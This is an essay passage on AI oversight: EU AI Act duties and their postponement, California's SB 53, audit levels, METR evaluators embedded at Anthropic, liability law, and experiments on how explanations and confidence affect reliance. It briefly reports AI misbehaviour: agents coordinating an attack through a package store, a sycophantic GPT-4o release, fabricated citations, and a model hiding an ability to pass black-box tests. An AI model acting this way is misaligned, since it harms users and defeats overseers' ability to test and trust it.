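Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life. Sellers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A seller who followed both articles carefully would supply much of an honest accuracy statement.

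No seller has to do so yet. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement allowed more time without fixing that problem.

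The Act also requires sellers of high-risk systems to collect data on how well the systems perform in use. The July regulation kept the date of this duty but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty can have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a voluntary template instead of the binding one provided for in the original law. A right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, which would help Vredenburgh's loan applicant, also depends on the postponed rules.

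The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers must give the EU's AI Office their technical documentation on request and tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks to society, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The public gets a summary of the training content, but most of the technical documentation stays with the regulator.

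California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. They can be fined up to $1 million for a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

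The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, one at a time.

SB 53 also leaves much of the framework's content to the company, so a company can make violations less likely by promising less. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

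### "Appropriate" accuracy for a system with many uses

The AI Act requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, but it gives no number. This is reasonable for a program that does one task, but the seller has to choose a sensible measure. If 10% of the applicants for a job are suitable, a program that rejects everyone is 90% accurate but useless. It would be better to state the share of suitable applicants the program accepts and the share of accepted applicants who are suitable.

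The appropriate level of error also depends on the alternative. If human recruiters overlook 30% of suitable applicants, a program that misses 20% could be an improvement, unless most of those it misses belong to one group.

A general chatbot has many uses, so no single set of test cases can measure its accuracy. The Act deals with this by making whoever chooses a high-risk use responsible for accuracy in that use. If a recruitment company turns a general-purpose model into a tool for ranking applicants, that company becomes responsible for the tool's accuracy. The company knows the applicants and the job, so it can test the tool better than the model's developer can.

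Rules based on a system's intended purpose leave a gap when users choose the use themselves. The seller specifies the intended purpose, so a company that sells its chatbot as a general assistant doesn't normally take on the duties for high-risk systems when people ask it about chest pain. Regulators could close part of the gap by requiring separate accuracy figures for a chatbot's most common sensitive uses, such as health and legal questions. Developers already classify their traffic by subject, so they know what those uses are. The figures would still leave out unusual uses, and someone would need to decide which answers were correct.

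### What regulators can find out for themselves

Regulators have more legal power than they did a year ago. For systems such as ChatGPT, which a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the July regulation lets the AI Office demand access and explanations, order the company to keep its data, question staff, copy records and appoint outside experts. A company that refuses a binding order can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

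However, inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. The AI Office also has no such powers over AI in medical devices and several other kinds of systems, which national authorities supervise.

Regulators may be limited more by staffing than by their legal powers. The Commission reported in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 employees, including lawyers and administrators, to oversee the whole industry. The July regulation calls for adequate resources and enough permanent technical staff, but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Even with enough experts, regulators would mostly be reading evidence that developers had selected from tests they designed themselves.

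In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed its official laboratory test. Volkswagen's software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The researchers measured the excess emissions without access to the software or help from the company. Regulators of chatbots could run similar checks by sending questions through ordinary customer accounts, provided the questions resemble what customers ask.

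Trade secret protections limit what the public can learn. SB 53 lets a company black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but the company must describe and justify the omissions and keep the originals for five years. EU officials generally may not disclose the confidential documents they see. A regulator may therefore know that the evidence for a company's claim is weak when the public has seen only the claim.

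### Grading audits

An outside auditor can see confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, but readers also need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to indicate this. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At level 4, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

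The levels would help readers interpret an auditor's report of no problems. METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had an agreed scope and relied on records that OpenAI supplied, so it would presumably rank near the bottom, however good the investigators were. But even the highest level would not show how often the auditors' methods catch a flaw, because a level describes only what the auditors could see and do. Experiments with planted flaws could help estimate that rate. The audited company also usually pays the auditors, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

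### Evaluators with desks at the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed closer oversight that September. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. He cited banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

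Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that a team from METR had started. Anthropic argues that evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety itself without helping attackers or competitors.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not normally see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. Anthropic fears that the design could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally share it when the need is great enough. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can black out passages only in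 narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

These terms would have helped in METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. People who work at a company every day can pick up useful facts in conversation and see tests that the company ran but didn't publish.

Critics doubt that the evaluators will be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

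Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to join the company. If the company's backers instead match its salaries, he says, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

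METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against this comparison, since Anthropic, its host, cannot have welcomed it. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR cannot stop a release. Amodei has moved towards his critics on this point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include audits and embedded evaluators.

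A legal requirement would help, but experience with bank supervision suggests it would not be enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. His 2009 report found that they had been too deferential to the banks, even though they had the full backing of the law. Rotating evaluators between companies and paying them from a common fund would reduce the pressure on them, though rotation would also make companies more worried about leaks.

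The arrangement also depends on staff feeling free to talk, because employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story.

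### What a developer could have foreseen

If an AI system causes harm, a court may have to decide whether its developer should have expected that harm. In British and American negligence law, a company is generally liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen, though the details need not have been foreseeable.

Two British cases show when an employer can be liable for an accident that nobody could have foreseen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords found the workmen's employers liable because burns are a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A chemical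 reaction that nobody knew about at the time threw the liquid over a colleague, and the Court of Appeal found the employer not liable.

A developer that cannot predict what its chatbot will tell a particular patient is probably closer to the first case, because developers know from published studies that chatbots sometimes reassure people who need urgent care. The second case better fits new kinds of behaviour, such as hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organising an attack through a store of software packages. That attack happened in July 2026, so other developers would now find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen one like it.

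Courts can often decide cases about AI systems without any explanation of the model. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, which the tribunal could decide without knowing how the chatbot had produced the answer.

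The July 2026 EU regulation contains a more specific test. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to sell a system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the seller lacks reasonable safeguards. The word "reproducible" suits systems whose answers vary at random, because a tester can measure how often an outcome recurs. Regulators will still have to decide whether an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 attempts counts as reproducible.

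When liability depends on what a developer knew, a system card that reports a rare failure creates legal risk because it is evidence that the developer knew about the failure. This gives developers a reason to test less or publish less. Courts can weaken that incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have tested for, as negligence law already allows. Legal duties to test and report weaken it further, because failing to do either is then a breach in itself.

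The EU is also changing its rules on defective products to cover software explicitly, for products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove negligence. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and they will be able to presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes proving one excessively difficult. In most member states, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company that released a chatbot as sycophantic as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could hardly use this defence, since OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk before that release and a test for it would have been easy to write.

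## Experiments on whether transparency helps people rely on AI to the right degree

Information about an AI system helps its users only if it leads them to better decisions. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) describes transparency as giving people an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, how it works and how to use it. To test whether transparency achieves this, researchers can show people different information about the same system and count their mistakes.

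*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right ones is *under-reliance*.

### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose a doctor looks at 100 X-rays and decides whether each shows a fracture. She then sees an AI system's answer and makes a final decision. These figures are invented:

| First answers | X-rays | Doctor's final answers |
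|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 right |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 20 | 15 right, 5 wrong (under-reliance) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 4 right, 6 wrong (over-reliance) |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 wrong |

The doctor ended up right on 84 X-rays, compared with 75 on her own. The AI system was right on 85, so she would have done slightly better by always following it. With perfectly appropriate reliance, she would have been right on 95.

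Her final answer matches the system's on 91 X-rays, but on most of these the two agreed from the start. Many studies report this kind of agreement rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that cases of initial agreement do not clearly show reliance.

The cases where the doctor and the system disagreed are more informative. She accepted the system's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it was right (75%) and kept her own in 4 of the 10 where she was right (40%). Researchers call these percentages *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that, in the experiment that introduced these measures, explanations affected how often people accepted right advice but did not significantly affect how often they resisted wrong advice.

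These measures require people to answer before they see the advice. If the questions are too hard to answer without advice, researchers compare groups who see different versions of the same advice.

### Showing people how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model multiplied facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw this formula and others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two facts or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same price.

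In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact model's formula were best at predicting its price estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than other people followed the eight-fact model's estimates without seeing its formula, even though the two-fact model was more accurate than they were.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this overestimate than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula also made people's estimates worse, and people with no model did best. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave similar results.

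The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out in a note that an apartment was unusual, showing the formula did almost no harm.

This model was much simpler than a chatbot, whose full workings nobody could show on one screen. The experiment is still relevant because seeing the model's workings did not help ordinary users catch errors, even though those workings were about as easy to follow as any could be. The result may not apply to specialists who look for faults in a model, because they have more time and a different task.

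### Explaining single answers

Most AI systems that offer explanations explain a single answer, not the whole model. Early experiments found that such explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more would have raised their score.

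Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

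On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

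The AI systems in that study were classifiers that chose between fixed answers. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, most of them from before chatbots were common. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations written by ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

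| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

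A language model can write a good argument for almost any answer, so its explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When a right answer came without sources, 71% of people wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, for example by giving population figures that put Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

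Sources let readers check an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who opened sources may already have been more careful. The experiment used only real, relevant sources, whereas chatbots sometimes cite sources that are irrelevant or don't exist.

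The best design depends on how accurate the system is. If people reacted as they did in this experiment, showing both explanations and sources would produce more correct decisions than showing sources alone, provided the system was right more than about 57% of the time. But people would also accept more of the system's errors.

In most studies from 2026, explanations affected people's confidence more than their accuracy, or affected neither. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect even on confidence, which averaged 5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale with or without explanations.

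*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a question-answering task, where explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. Like sources, such explanations can be easier to check than the answer itself.

### What readers infer from fluent text

A chatbot's explanation could at least show the model's confidence in its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether it does with 301 people and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

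The models' confidence, measured by token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information about accuracy in the token probabilities did not reach them through the text. On multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. They would probably overestimate less on ordinary questions, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

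In another experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were also much more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure".

People often rely on answers that express neither certainty nor doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 68% of the time when it began with the neutral "I would answer it's", compared with 96% for "I am certain it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

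Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers did not improve. They knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

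### Confidence figures

A system can also state its confidence as a number. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, given eight facts about that person from the 1994 US census. A simple classifier gave advice, and half of the participants also saw how often it was right on similar cases, for example "9 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

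People who saw the classifier's confidence switched to its answer much more often when that confidence was above 80%, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see it. People who didn't see it switched about equally often whatever the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the system is right on a certain kind of case with probability c and the person with probability h. Following the system is better whenever c is greater than h, so showing people its confidence can improve their decisions only if it helps them find the cases where h is greater. In this experiment, the cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people, who were less accurate than it at every level of its confidence. They would therefore have done best by always following it.

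Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the classifier by letting them see the person's marital status while hiding it from the classifier. This made no significant difference, perhaps because hiding it lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. A doctor who can examine the patient has a much greater advantage over a system that reads only the notes.

People and the AI made different mistakes on the beer reviews, and many of the reviews that the AI got wrong were easy for people. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than people or the AI alone. However, Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the answer without the confidence, so the improvement may not have come from showing the confidence.

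Poor calibration can do harm even when people have information the system lacks. If a system displays 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, a doctor who is right 75% of the time may defer to it and lose 15 percentage points of accuracy.

Research on language models has not produced a reliably better display. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking the uncertain parts of a chatbot's answer. Marking individual word-pieces led people to agree with the chatbot more often, which helps only when the chatbot is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

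Telling people how accurate an AI is overall may not be enough either. The participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they scored only 50% with its help. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it. Everyone was told the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without that information.

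### Answers that express doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt in words. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI. The others saw answers from a made-up AI search engine, with text adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were correct. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt.

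| Group | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 63.9% |
| AI that sometimes wrote "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 67.9% |
| AI that sometimes wrote "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 72.8% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically significant improvement over the AI that expressed no doubt. It helped mainly by making people less likely to accept wrong answers. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw this wording with it were right 52% of the time, compared with 44% when the same AI expressed no doubt. When the AI was right, the wording lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points.

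The researchers had assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It still helped, probably because it prompted people to check. A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help more, though this experiment didn't test one.

The group without AI did best because 93% of its answers came at least partly from people's own internet searches, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never expressed doubt. The result also depends on the AI's low accuracy. Access to the AI raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 32 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better system, they would be more accurate overall with it once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

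First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25. A company that chooses its chatbot's wording based on what users like would therefore tend to remove a phrase that makes users more accurate.

### Doctors, officials and auditors

Most of these participants were online workers who spent about half an hour or less on questions that did not affect them. Doctors know more and have more at stake, so they might judge an AI's advice better.

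Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Advice from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

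Clinicians therefore made much the same mistake as the online workers. The results for confidence scores are better. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which doctors' diagnoses were more accurate when AI advice came with confidence scores than when it didn't.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) suggests that doctors may resist trusting ChatGPT even when it is right. The doctors in Goh's trial may also have asked GPT-4 worse questions than the researchers did, which was part of the problem in the Oxford trial with the public.

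The evidence on officials is more limited. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no sign that they followed the algorithm more readily. But the civil servants may have been unusually wary, because the study took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm had contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud.

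An official who relies on a system appropriately may still be unable to make it understandable to the people it affects. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue that public bodies tend to publish technical material that citizens can neither understand nor act on. They also note that recommendations from academic research often don't work in clinics and other real settings.

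Auditors have an advantage over all these groups because they can test a system as often as they like. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that seeing inside it is neither. The user experiments support part of this, since seeing a model's workings did not help people notice its errors. But running a model is not sufficient when an auditor suspects that it is hiding an ability, because a model that perfectly imitated a weaker one would pass any black-box test.

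Longer tasks give people more opportunities to miss errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a chatbot's replies while people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those of the 77 participants who relied most on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

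The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a good product would be. Participants saw wrong answers to half of the medical questions and about a sixth of the beer reviews. A doctor whose system errs once in 200 cases may stop checking its answers long before the first mistake, and these experiments were too short to show whether that happens.

Weapons are rare in luggage, so airports face the same problem. Their X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags, which lets supervisors measure how many the screeners catch. A hospital could do something similar in training sessions. It could give its doctors past cases with known outcomes, add wrong AI advice to a few of them, and count how often the doctors accept it.
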